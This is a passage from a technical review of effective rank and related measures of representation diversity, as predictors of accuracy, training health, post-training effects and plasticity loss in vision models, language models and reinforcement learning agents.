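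The main test used I-JEPA, a method that predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image. In one set of runs, effective rank rose sharply early in training and then fell rapidly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. Thilak and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare each measure's ranking of the models with their ranking by accuracy. A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical. When they varied one setting at a time, τ was 0.82 for LiDAR and 0.58 for RankMe. The model with the highest LiDAR had an accuracy of 67.9%, the one with the highest RankMe had 56.8%, and the best available model had 70.6%.

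Their control experiments suggest that most of this gain did not come from the discounting. RankMe computed on altered images scored 0.75, and the model selected using it was as accurate as the one selected using LiDAR. When they varied all settings at random, LiDAR scored 0.84, ordinary RankMe 0.83 and RankMe on altered images 0.90.

### Accuracy across 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues ran the broadest test, using 260 trained vision models from public repositories. Of these, 209 had learned from labels, 32 were self-supervised and 19 combined the two. For each model, they measured the final representation and fitted a linear probe by least squares. They then computed the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy on six datasets. They grouped closely related models when estimating statistical significance, because variants of one network are not independent observations.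 In the table, non-significant correlations are in brackets.

| Dataset | TwoNN | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | 0.24 | (−0.14) | 0.23 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | 0.22 | (−0.05) | (0.10) |
| Food-101 (dishes) | −0.37 | 0.38 | (−0.10) | 0.41 |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | −0.76 | (0.09) | (−0.20) | 0.41 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | (0.01) | 0.30 |
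| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.26 |

TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours, predicted accuracy most reliably, and its correlation with accuracy was negative on every dataset. RankMe's correlation with accuracy was weakly positive. A researcher would therefore conclude that accurate models have simpler representations if they used TwoNN and richer ones if they used RankMe, so the claim that richer is better has no clear meaning unless the measure is specified.

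Much of RankMe's correlation with accuracy probably reflects model size. Wider layers tend to have higher RankMe, and wider models are usually larger and more accurate. After Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by width, the correlation was no longer significant on five datasets and became clearly negative on satellite images. Dividing by width can overcorrect, but not when the spectrum is nearly flat, as it was for some of these models. TwoNN, by contrast, still predicted accuracy on every dataset except Places-365 after the same researchers controlled for the number of parameters.

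The pooled figures also hide large differences between kinds of model. These are the results for CIFAR-100:

| Group | Models | TwoNN | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXT | 52 | −0.81 | 0.82 | (0.27) | (−0.20) |
| RegNet | 63 | −0.56 | 0.90 | −0.54 | 0.47 |
| ResNet | 64 | (−0.06) | 0.84 | (−0.42) | 0.53 |
| Vision transformer | 55 | −0.56 | 0.60 | (0.11) | 0.48 |
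| Self-supervised | 32 | −0.69 | (0.23) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Supervised | 209 | −0.56 | 0.30 | −0.36 | (0.12) |

Within a single architecture, RankMe was a significant predictor in 23 of the 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. Width may account for much of this, since the correlation in the RegNet row goes from 0.90 to −0.54 after the division. TwoNN also has exceptions. Among ResNets, it was significant on only two of the six datasets, ImageNet and Flowers-102.

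The training objective matters just as much. For self-supervised models, stable rank correlated positively with accuracy on all six datasets, by between 0.37 and 0.89. For supervised models, the correlation was significant on only three datasets, and on one of those it was negative. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute this difference to the losses, because many self-supervised methods are explicitly designed to spread representations out and supervised training isn't. A low stable rank may therefore mean that training partly failed in a self-supervised model, but in a supervised model it could just reflect what the labels require. The self-supervised correlations are imprecise, though, because they come from only 32 models.

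Even the choice of classifier can change the sign of the correlation between RankMe and accuracy. When Arputharaj and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image, width-corrected RankMe correlated positively with accuracy on ImageNet (0.20) and Places-365 (0.28) but negatively on Flowers-102 (−0.26) and EuroSAT (−0.22).

The study also contradicts the claim that an α near 1 is best. Among models with α below 1, those with α closer to 1 tended to be less accurate on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365.

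None of this refutes Garrido and colleagues' claim. They compared runs of one method and measured embeddings, which public repositories rarely provide. RankMe is a poor guide for ranking unrelated models by their final representations, the more ambitious use that the 260-model study tested.

### How one cloud can be both rich and simple

The negative correlation for TwoNN and the positive one for stable rank are compatible if good representations form tight clusters. Suppose a model sorts images of 100 kinds of object into 100 small clusters whose centres are all equally far apart. Within each cluster, the images differ along only three directions. The centres span 99 directions and account for nearly all the variance, so effective rank, the participation ratio and stable rank are all about 99. Each image's nearest neighbours are in its own cluster, so with enough images TwoNN gives about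 3. Both properties help a classifier, because the clusters are easy to separate and the images within each one vary little. This would also explain why TwoNN did best on datasets of distinct objects and worse on scenes.

Supervised training can push this arrangement to its limit. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers past the point where the classifiers stopped making errors on the training set. The last-layer vectors of each class converged toward their average. After centring, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C−1) between any two of the C classes. Because the centred averages add up to zero, they span only C−1 independent directions. If the classes are equally common, the covariance matrix at this limit has C−1 equal nonzero eigenvalues,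 and every spectral measure gives C−1. A classifier with ten classes therefore ends up using nine directions, even in a layer with 512 dimensions.

The classifiers worked well on new images, and their test accuracy generally improved as the collapse progressed, even though nine directions out of 512 would count as a severe failure by the standards of dimensional collapse. A linear readout needs only nine directions to separate ten classes, which fits the ceiling that Garrido and colleagues derived.

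If a representation gives every dog the same vector, it can't be reused to distinguish poodles from beagles. Real networks don't collapse classes completely, but the effect is still visible. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that losses that separated the ImageNet classes more strongly gave higher accuracy on ImageNet but less useful features for other tasks.

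Collapse can help a model detect unfamiliar inputs. If all familiar images lie close to a few points, an image that lands elsewhere stands out. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports that stronger neural collapse in a layer improves detection but weakens generalisation to new data. The same loss of diversity can therefore be good or bad, depending on the model's task.

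Language models are less likely to reach this state. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has far more classes than dimensions, so a limit of C−1 directions has no effect. Most texts also have several plausible next tokens, which prevents the model from reaching zero training error.

### A number that rises while the model gets worse

Correlations between finished models don't show whether a measure can monitor a single training run. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) tested this with synthetic images generated from three known factors, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. Because the factors are known, it is possible to check directly what information a model has kept. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted linear readouts of the three factors and averaged their R², the share of a factor's variance that a readout explains on new images.

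The models were small encoders trained with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method that pushes embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. In nine of ten runs, the average R² rose and then dropped abruptly by 0.14 to 0.28, without returning to its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising. Kakati then examined 13 declining runs, including four with a wider projector. Between a checkpoint before the drop and the end of training, RankMe rose in all 13 runs, and centred RankMe and the participation ratio both rose in 11. The median RankMe of the embeddings was above 15.9 out of a possible 16 throughout.

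In each encoder, one particular combination of the three factors was no longer readable, while the others still were. In a 96-dimensional representation, losing one meaningful direction hardly affects the total, and variance spreading over other directions can easily outweigh the loss.

These measures were poor guides for choosing a checkpoint. In the declining runs, the checkpoints with the highest RankMe and the lowest loss always came at or after the start of the drop. The checkpoint chosen by LiDAR came before the drop in only one run. Choosing by any of the three lost a median of 0.21 in R², no better than taking the last checkpoint. Of the eleven signals that Kakati tracked, eight had better values in the declining runs than in the runs that kept what they had learned.

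How often this happens in practice is unknown. The encoders had only 0.7 million parameters, and the decline disappeared when the two copies of an image had slightly different shapes. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches, showed no decline on the same images. The factors became harder to read, but the information may still have been there. Still, this one counterexample shows that a rising effective rank does not guarantee that a model keeps what it has learned.

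### The same question in language models

Much less evidence exists for language models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers within a model rather than different models. Each layer's output was used to represent whole texts in 32 tasks, such as sorting texts into categories and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

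Skean and colleagues also measured prompt entropy, the logarithm of the effective rank of one text's token vectors, computed without centring them. In Pythia, prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, so the representations seem to be least diverse roughly where they are most useful. They interpret the dip as a balance between discarding noise and keeping the information that matters.

The dip in prompt entropy is probably not what makes the intermediate layers good. Intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT, which reads a whole text at once and kept a high prompt entropy throughout, and in Mamba, which processes text without attention and had a fairly flat curve. The dip may also reflect little about ordinary tokens, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced a similar dip mostly to the extremely long vector of the first token.

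Prompt entropy is also the wrong measure for these tasks, because it describes how the tokens within one text differ, while telling texts apart depends on how their overall representations differ. Skean and colleagues define a separate measure for that, dataset entropy, which averages the tokens of each text first. They suggest that compressing tokens too much can make texts harder to separate. If so, the middle layers should do worse on these tasks, not better.

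One study found that, for Pythia-410M, all its measures were strongly related to task performance. But it used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1, so the results can't show whether higher or lower values go with better performance. The measures most strongly related to performance don't measure diversity. Two test whether a text keeps a distinctive representation after small changes such as swapped letters, and another describes how sharply the path turns from one token's vector to the next.

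Meaningless input can produce high prompt entropy. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones, prompt entropy rose, especially in the first few layers. It also did not change consistently in models that developers had adapted to represent texts better. One such version of Llama 3 8B had higher prompt entropy than the original and another had lower, although both had become less sensitive to small changes in the text.

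## How pretraining and post-training change the number

In a healthy pretraining run, effective rank falls, rises and then falls again while the loss steadily decreases. Li and colleagues found this pattern in published training checkpoints from two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Post-training is harder to interpret because Li's group found that effective rank rises during supervised fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues found that it falls.

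### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For each text, they kept the last layer's vector for the last token.

At the start of training, while the learning rate ramps up, the models' representations rapidly collapse onto a few directions and the models write repetitive text. After 1,000 steps, one of OLMo-2 7B's continuations repeats the word "dark" dozens of times. Effective rank then grows two- to threefold, before falling again as variance concentrates along the largest directions. OLMo-2 7B may go through further rounds of growth and decline in effective rank later in its run of about 4 trillion tokens.

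The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers, on other text collections, and with different numbers and lengths of texts. The error bars reflect only the choice of texts, because the researchers could not repeat the training runs with new seeds.

The collapse and recovery are well established. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) measured the singular-value version of effective rank in three Pythia models on seven sets of test prompts. On every set, effective rank fell by 50% to 90%, reached its minimum within the first 32 to 256 of 143,000 training steps, and then partly recovered. Billa also trained six small transformers on tasks such as sorting and multiplication, and effective rank collapsed within about 1,000 steps for every task and model size.

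The late compression has less support. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a sharp drop, a recovery and a late decline in Pythia-1.4B, using a different measure of dimension, computed separately for each of 96 documents. But it uses the same public checkpoints as Li's group, so the agreement doesn't show that other training runs would behave the same way.

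Billa argues that the collapse and recovery can serve as an early sign of a new ability, because they came before the small models learned any of the hard tasks. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the collapse happens near the start of every run and so comes before anything the model learns later. Effective rank also did not predict which hard task a model would learn first.

These phases do matter for monitoring. An alarm that went off whenever effective rank fell would go off twice in a normal pretraining run.

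### What the models learn in each phase

To find out what the models were learning, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a purely statistical ∞-gram model. For each token, the ∞-gram model finds the longest preceding string that also occurs in the training data, then looks up what followed that string and how often. The string is usually short; on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, it was four tokens or fewer 72% of the time. Li and colleagues define memorisation as the rank correlation between the probabilities the two models give to the correct answers.

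Memorisation rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved mostly during compression, rising suddenly once memorisation had levelled off. Li's group concludes that models learn short patterns while their representations expand, and longer-range dependencies while they compress.

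The timing fits this account, but it also fits a simpler explanation. TriviaQA mostly tests factual knowledge, and many of the facts probably appear only rarely in the training text. A model may just need more training to learn them, whether or not its representations are compressing.

SciQ accuracy also correlated negatively with effective rank across checkpoints. The correlation was between −0.64 and −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B, so more accurate checkpoints tended to have less diverse representations. The p-values are tiny, but they were calculated as if checkpoints from one run were independent observations, and any two quantities that drift during training will correlate.

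### Why common and rare tokens could produce the phases

Li's group explains the phases with a toy model. Each input belongs to a class, which stands for the next token. The model multiplies the input by one matrix to get a representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix, W, to get a score for each class. It is trained with cross-entropy, the same loss used to train language models.

Let F be the matrix of representations, with one row per input. Let A hold the prediction errors, which are the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the correct class and minus 0 for the others. Under gradient descent with learning rate η,

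dF/dt = −ηAWᵀ and dW/dt = −ηFᵀA.

It follows that FᵀF and WWᵀ change at the same rate. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and F and W share the same principal directions. Each singular value of F then changes at the rate

|dσᵢ/dt| = η |gᵢ| σᵢ,

where gᵢ measures how much of the remaining prediction error lies along direction i. At the start of training, the size of gᵢ depends on the number of examples in the most common class, so the model learns common classes first.

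In the main simulation, the representation has only two dimensions. The model first separates the common classes, and both matrices line up with the directions that separate them. It then becomes more confident about those classes, the cloud spreads out, and effective rank rises. When the model starts to separate the rare classes, it has no unused directions, so it has to reuse the existing ones. After about 200 steps, the larger eigenvalue grows faster than the smaller one, and effective rank falls.

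The growth formula alone doesn't explain this fall. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by half, they become 3 and 1.5, which leaves the variance shares and the effective rank unchanged. Variance concentrates only if gᵢ is larger for the dominant direction. This happens in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Compression disappeared when all classes were equally common. It also disappeared when the representation had three dimensions for four classes, which makes sense because four class averages span only three directions after centring. Effective rank rose quickly and levelled off when the loss was squared error instead of cross-entropy.

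Language models meet both conditions for compression, because a few tokens are extremely common and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of a layer. But Li and colleagues ran their controls only in the toy model, which is linear and assumes that learning from one input never changes the representation of another. A stronger test would be to train a real language model on text with more even token frequencies and check whether the compression weakens.

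### Which directions a model needs

Pythia-1B answers SciQ questions about as well without its ten largest directions, but does very badly with only those ten. Li and colleagues found the same in larger models, and when they deleted or kept the top fifty:

| Model | All directions | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 | Without the top 10 | Without the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
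| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

SciQ has four answer options, so random guessing scores 0.25. All three models do worse than guessing with only their top ten directions, and only slightly better with fifty.

This is good evidence that the model uses low-variance directions, but the comparison is uneven. Pythia-1B's layers have 2,048 dimensions, so keeping ten directions deletes 2,038, while the opposite test deletes only ten. Keeping only ten low-variance directions might be just as harmful. A fairer control would keep or delete the same number of directions from different parts of the spectrum.

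SciQ accuracy hardly depends on the large directions that dominate the participation ratio, so effective rank is better for detecting a loss of useful small directions.

### Effective rank in the Tülu models

For post-training, Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They kept the same 15,000 web texts as the probe corpus. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. This is one sequence of stages in one model, so it is unclear how often this happens.

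They explain the rise during DPO by comparing it with contrastive learning in vision. If a and b measure how much training has raised the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, the DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(a − b) = −log [eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)],

where σ here is the logistic function. This is a contrastive loss with one negative example, and contrastive losses tend to spread image representations out. The analogy is loose, however. SimCLR acts directly on the vectors for different images, but DPO acts on the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt. Nothing in the formula requires the vectors for unrelated web texts to move apart.

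They suggest that the expansion during SFT reflects memorised instructions and makes the model less robust to unfamiliar data. To test this, they took OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on a set of assistant conversations from Anthropic, with five seeds. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on held-out conversations from that set, but on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions and responses, the loss levelled off or got slightly worse.

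They also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge which version gave better answers. As pretraining went on and effective rank rose, the win rate of the version fine-tuned on Anthropic's data fell from 14% to 9%. Models with more pretraining therefore seem more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data.

This experiment varies the amount of pretraining, which changes much else about a model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of effective rank. It also doesn't test whether the rise in rank *during* SFT causes the loss of robustness. The rise in rank over pretraining is a little odd, because rank correlates negatively with SciQ accuracy in the same model. The two analyses presumably cover different parts of the run.

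### What pass@k shows about reinforcement learning

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Estimating it from just k attempts is noisy, so researchers usually generate a larger number, N, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the N are all wrong. With 512 attempts, of which two are correct, pass@1 is 0.4%, pass@16 is 6% and pass@256 is 75%. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

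Li and colleagues used 512 attempts per problem on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, Tülu scored higher than its starting checkpoint at pass@16 but lower at pass@256. Some intermediate checkpoints also beat the final model at pass@256.

A benchmark with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the starting model solves one problem 5% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Its average is 3% at pass@1, 35% at pass@16 and 96% at pass@256. Reinforcement learning then raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average becomes 45% at pass@1 and about 50% with any larger number of attempts. The trained model does better than the starting model at 1 and 16 attempts but worse at 256, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

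Li's group suggests that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. However, pass@256 reflects the variety of a model's outputs, which can shrink just because the model becomes more confident in its usual answer. Many attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right final answer with faulty reasoning. Effective rank and pass@256 fell in the same training run, but one run isn't enough to show that the first fall caused the second.

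Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower effective rank. Gan and colleagues used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, to train a 4-billion-parameter model to operate web pages. At a middle learning rate, the effective rank of a late layer fell from about 9 to near 1. At a higher rate, it stayed at or above its starting value, but the model trained at that rate failed every task. On another set of tasks, training raised the success rate from 20% to 42%, and effective rank was 6.9 before training and 7.1 after.

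### A falling number over four fine-tuning stages

Liu and colleagues studied the effects of fine-tuning a model several times in a row. Their main example is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained on general instructions, then mathematics, then code, then refusals of unsafe requests. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable update, here of rank at most 16, to selected weight matrices.

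After every stage, they measured effective rank as a fraction of the layer's width. They also trained a copy of each checkpoint for a small, fixed amount on a task that was new to it, and recorded the score. This future-task score measures plasticity. The target score measures the skill that each stage was supposed to teach.

| Checkpoint | Target score | Effective rank / width | Future-task score |
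|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| After code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| After safety | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |
| After a refresh stage | not given | 0.64 | 65.2 |

They explain the link by the number of examples needed to learn a new task. If the task depends on a direction v, and the representations have variance σᵥ² along it, that number grows roughly as 1/σᵥ². Halving the variance roughly doubles the number of examples needed, so a model with a fixed training budget would learn less.

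Across the first five checkpoints, effective rank has a correlation of 0.993 with the future-task score, which fits this explanation. But the number of completed stages has a correlation of −0.985 with the same score, so anything that changes steadily with the amount of training would look like a good predictor.

The refresh stage, a short extra round of training on general instructions, is more informative because it breaks this pattern. Both numbers go back up even though the model has had more training than at any earlier stage. The new score is also close to 65.5, the value interpolated from the earlier checkpoints at a rank of 0.64. Still, the refresh reversed every other change the researchers tracked, including a drop in the entropy of the model's predictions, and it may have restored general skills that help with the future task directly. Effective rank could have risen as a symptom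 of the recovery without contributing to it.

Results from other models support this. In each of four models from three families, code training had the lowest score on a combined index of collapse and the highest future-task score, followed in order by mathematics, long reasoning and safety. The study was designed to use equal amounts of training in each stage. If it did, the amount of training can't explain the ordering, but some kinds of data may simply prepare models better for the future task.

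The whole study warrants caution. The main table has no error bars and doesn't name the layer or the future task. The text describes a regression to test whether effective rank predicts future learning better than the current score, validation loss and amount of training do, but gives no coefficients. Several tables list checks with an "expected interpretation" or the "evidence needed" instead of results. One passage doesn't specify whether the larger model was Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B. The text also describes the target score as rising at every stage, though it dips after the code stage.

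The effective rank values are also surprisingly high. A value of 0.74 means about 1,140 effective directions out of 1,536, which requires a fairly flat spectrum. But this model is one of those in which *Model Internal Sleuthing* found huge activations. If one or two components hold at least half of the variance, as they did in the middle layers of such models, effective rank cannot exceed about 7% of the width. Liu and colleagues may have measured a different layer, rescaled the vectors or removed outliers, but their description mentions only centring. Publishing the eigenvalues would clear this up.

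### Why the two studies disagree about SFT

The two groups measured different things in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Fine-tuning data | One broad mixture of instructions | Four stages, three of them specialised |
| Update method | Tülu's standard recipe, which updates all weights | LoRA with rank 16 |
| Layer | Last | Not stated in the main table |
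| Token positions | Last token of each text | Every token |
| Probe corpus | 15,000 web texts | 12,000 prompts with responses, from six domains |
| Centring | Yes | Yes |
| Divided by width | No | Yes |

Dividing by width can't explain the opposite signs, and neither can the formula, since both groups centre the vectors and use eigenvalue shares. Most of the fall came in the specialised stages, but they don't explain its direction, because the number had already dropped from 0.74 to 0.71 after training on general instructions, the stage most like Tülu's SFT.

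The choice of layer is probably not the main reason either. Effective rank also fell in Wang's healthy fine-tuning runs, where it was measured at the last layer, as in the Tülu measurements, and over every token of instruction-and-response texts, as in the Qwen2.5 ones. *ShiftRAG* (2026) likewise reports that models trained for both retrieval and text generation have lower effective rank across tokens in late layers than the models they started from.

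This makes token positions and the probe corpus the most likely explanations. For example, fine-tuning could teach a model to represent response tokens differently from prompt tokens. In a corpus of prompts and responses, that difference would add variance along one axis. If a cloud has equal variance in 500 directions and one new axis accounts for a fifth of the total, effective rank falls from 500 to about 238, even though the original 500 directions still have equal variance. The last tokens of ordinary web texts would show little of this effect, and their representations might even spread out as the model learns new distinctions.

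Evidence from an unusual kind of fine-tuning also supports a role for the corpus. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model that researchers retrained on time series, such as sensor readings. Its average effective rank fell only moderately on time series but sharply on text. Effective rank rose in the middle layers and fell near both ends of the network, so the direction of the change depends on which layers a researcher measures.

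LoRA could contribute too, because it confines each weight matrix's update to a few directions. Liu and colleagues planned to check this with a run that updated all the weights, but they don't report its result separately.

Measuring the weights instead of the representations can't settle the disagreement. *GRRR* (2026) found that SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged, even when the model's behaviour changes. The representations can still change a great deal. Suppose a matrix multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1, and its inputs have variances of 1 and 100 along those directions. The output variances are both 100, so the effective rank is 2. If training swaps the two multipliers, the output variances become 1 and 10,000 and the effective rank falls to almost exactly 1, but the matrix's singular values stay the same.

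Counting features also gives mixed results. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the learned features of models before and after post-training. SFT added many new features and erased some existing ones, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the existing ones. Effective rank could rise or fall under SFT, depending on whether the new features add more variety than the erased ones provided.

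A direct test would be fairly easy, because Tülu's developers have released a checkpoint from each stage. A researcher could measure effective rank before and after SFT on both web texts and instruction data, first using only the last token and then every token. If effective rank rose in some of these four comparisons and fell in others, the two studies would not really conflict. If it rose in all four, their disagreement would have to come from the models or the training.

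## Whether losing diversity predicts brittleness

A brittle model may be unable to learn new tasks, which is called loss of plasticity, or it may handle changed or adversarial inputs badly. When a model loses plasticity, the rank of its representations often falls, but the fall doesn't reliably come first. However, using more directions in its representations can make a model more vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

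### Networks that learn from their own predictions

Much of the evidence on plasticity comes from reinforcement learning agents that play video games or control simulated robots. An agent's learning problem keeps changing, because as it improves it reaches new situations and has to revise its predictions. Many agents use a value network, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The network learns to match the target

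r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The Q in the target is an older copy of the same network. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the network partly learns from its own predictions.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that bootstrapping can shrink a network's representations. (This Kumar is not the first author of the skull picture study.) They counted how many of the largest singular values in the last hidden layer are needed to reach 99% of the total. They call this count "effective rank", but it is closer to the 95% count, with singular values in place of variances. "Feature rank" is a less confusing name.

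In one study, deep Q-networks learned from recordings of Atari games without playing them, a setup called offline reinforcement learning. After an initial period, their feature rank fell, often to between 20 and 100 in a layer with 512 units, and their scores generally fell with it. Rank still fell when the networks had four times as much data. When agents gathered their own data by playing, training more on the same experience made rank fall further and lowered scores.

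Control experiments pointed to bootstrapping as the cause. Rank did not collapse when the targets contained only the rewards that actually followed, with no predicted values. In a small grid world where Kumar and colleagues could calculate the true values, a network trained on those values also kept a much higher rank. Resetting the network to random weights before each new set of targets did not prevent the collapse, so the cause was the targets rather than how long the network had been trained.

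Their explanation is that gradient descent, with limited training, learns strong patterns better than weak ones. In a simplified model, the predictions after a round of training are

Q_new = A(R + γPQ_old),

where R holds the rewards, P passes value back from later states to earlier ones, and A shrinks the weak directions. Starting from zero, k rounds give Q = AMR, with

M = I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1), where S = γPA.

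Suppose S multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.1. After one round, M gives both a weight of 1. After five rounds the weights are 4.1 and 1.1, and with more rounds they approach 10 and 1.1. Repeating the process therefore reduces the second direction's weight relative to the first from equal to about one ninth.

Some of this concentration is harmless, because the exact solution, which has the same form without the shrinking by A, can also give most of the weight to a few directions. The harm comes from losing distinctions that the true values depend on. In the grid world, a linear readout of the features fit the true values steadily worse as rank fell.

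Kumar and colleagues tested whether low rank itself was hurting the agents by adding a penalty that evened out the singular values. The penalty improved offline DQN in all 16 games they tried, by a median of 74.5%. But when DQN gathered its own data, it lowered the median score by 11.5%. They describe the penalty as treating a symptom.

### Fitting new targets

A falling game score is an indirect sign of lost plasticity, because an agent can also play badly for other reasons. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) therefore tested learning ability directly. They trained saved checkpoints of an agent for 50,000 steps each to copy the outputs of a randomly initialised network, then measured the remaining error. Later checkpoints had modestly higher error in most of the Atari games.

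The same thing happened outside reinforcement learning when they trained each network on 30 random target functions in a row, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks got worse at fitting each new function. Networks with about a million parameters improved, so a long sequence of tasks does not always reduce plasticity.

Feature rank and the ability to fit new targets did not always decline together. Lyle and colleagues measure rank by counting the singular values above a fixed threshold, so a network whose features all shrink toward zero gets a rank of zero. Rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. If nearly every reward is zero, the network can match its targets by predicting zero everywhere, so training does little to make it tell states apart. In games with frequent rewards, agents became worse at fitting new targets without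 a consistent fall in rank.

In games where an agent called Rainbow failed to reach human level, the results formed two clusters: agents with low feature rank, which scored less than half as well as an average human, and agents with high rank, which tended to do better. One agent playing a version of Pong with sparse rewards began to improve only after its rank had recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough rank appears to be necessary but not sufficient for learning.

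Another of their experiments suggests that adding directions to the representation isn't enough to improve performance. They gave Rainbow's final layer extra features from a randomly initialised network, and its scores hardly changed. A different method kept some of the network's outputs close to their initial values, and this improved the scores by changing how the earlier layers learned. Low rank in the last hidden layer may therefore be a sign of damage elsewhere in the network.

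### Long training without bootstrapping

Bootstrapping can't be the only cause of plasticity loss, since ordinary image classifiers lose plasticity too. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) paired up ImageNet's 1,000 categories to make thousands of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the same network was trained for 250 passes through 1,200 images and then tested on 200 new ones. Later tasks were as difficult as earlier ones on average, so a decline in accuracy means the network was getting worse at learning. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network did little better than a linear classifier, and at some learning rates it did worse.

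Dohare and colleagues then tracked rank while an 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 categories of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. The old network was more accurate at first but fell behind after 40 categories, and its final accuracy was 5% lower. Its feature rank fell during the experiment, and a growing share of its units were almost never active. (They call their measure "stable rank", but it is the same 99% count that Kumar and colleagues used.)

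The result was more dramatic for a simulated ant robot trained to walk forward on a floor with constant friction. The learning algorithm was PPO, which developers also use to train language models from human feedback. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most units became dormant, rank fell and the weights kept growing. Because these changes happened together, the experiment can't show which of them stopped the ant from learning.

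In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at PPO, which trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict rewards. They counted the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance in the actor's last hidden layer. This count can differ greatly from the earlier one, which used the sum of the singular values. If one singular value is 1,000 and 511 others are 1, it takes 497 directions to reach 99% of the sum but only one to reach 99% of the variance.

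The actor's rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight simulated robot experiments, which covered four tasks with two kinds of unit each. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. Making more passes over each batch of experience made both rank and performance collapse sooner.

Rank often falls because units die. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training makes its input negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and receives no gradient, so gradient descent can't revive it. When nearly all the units in the actor's last hidden layer had died, the agent chose actions almost at random and behaved the same way in every state.

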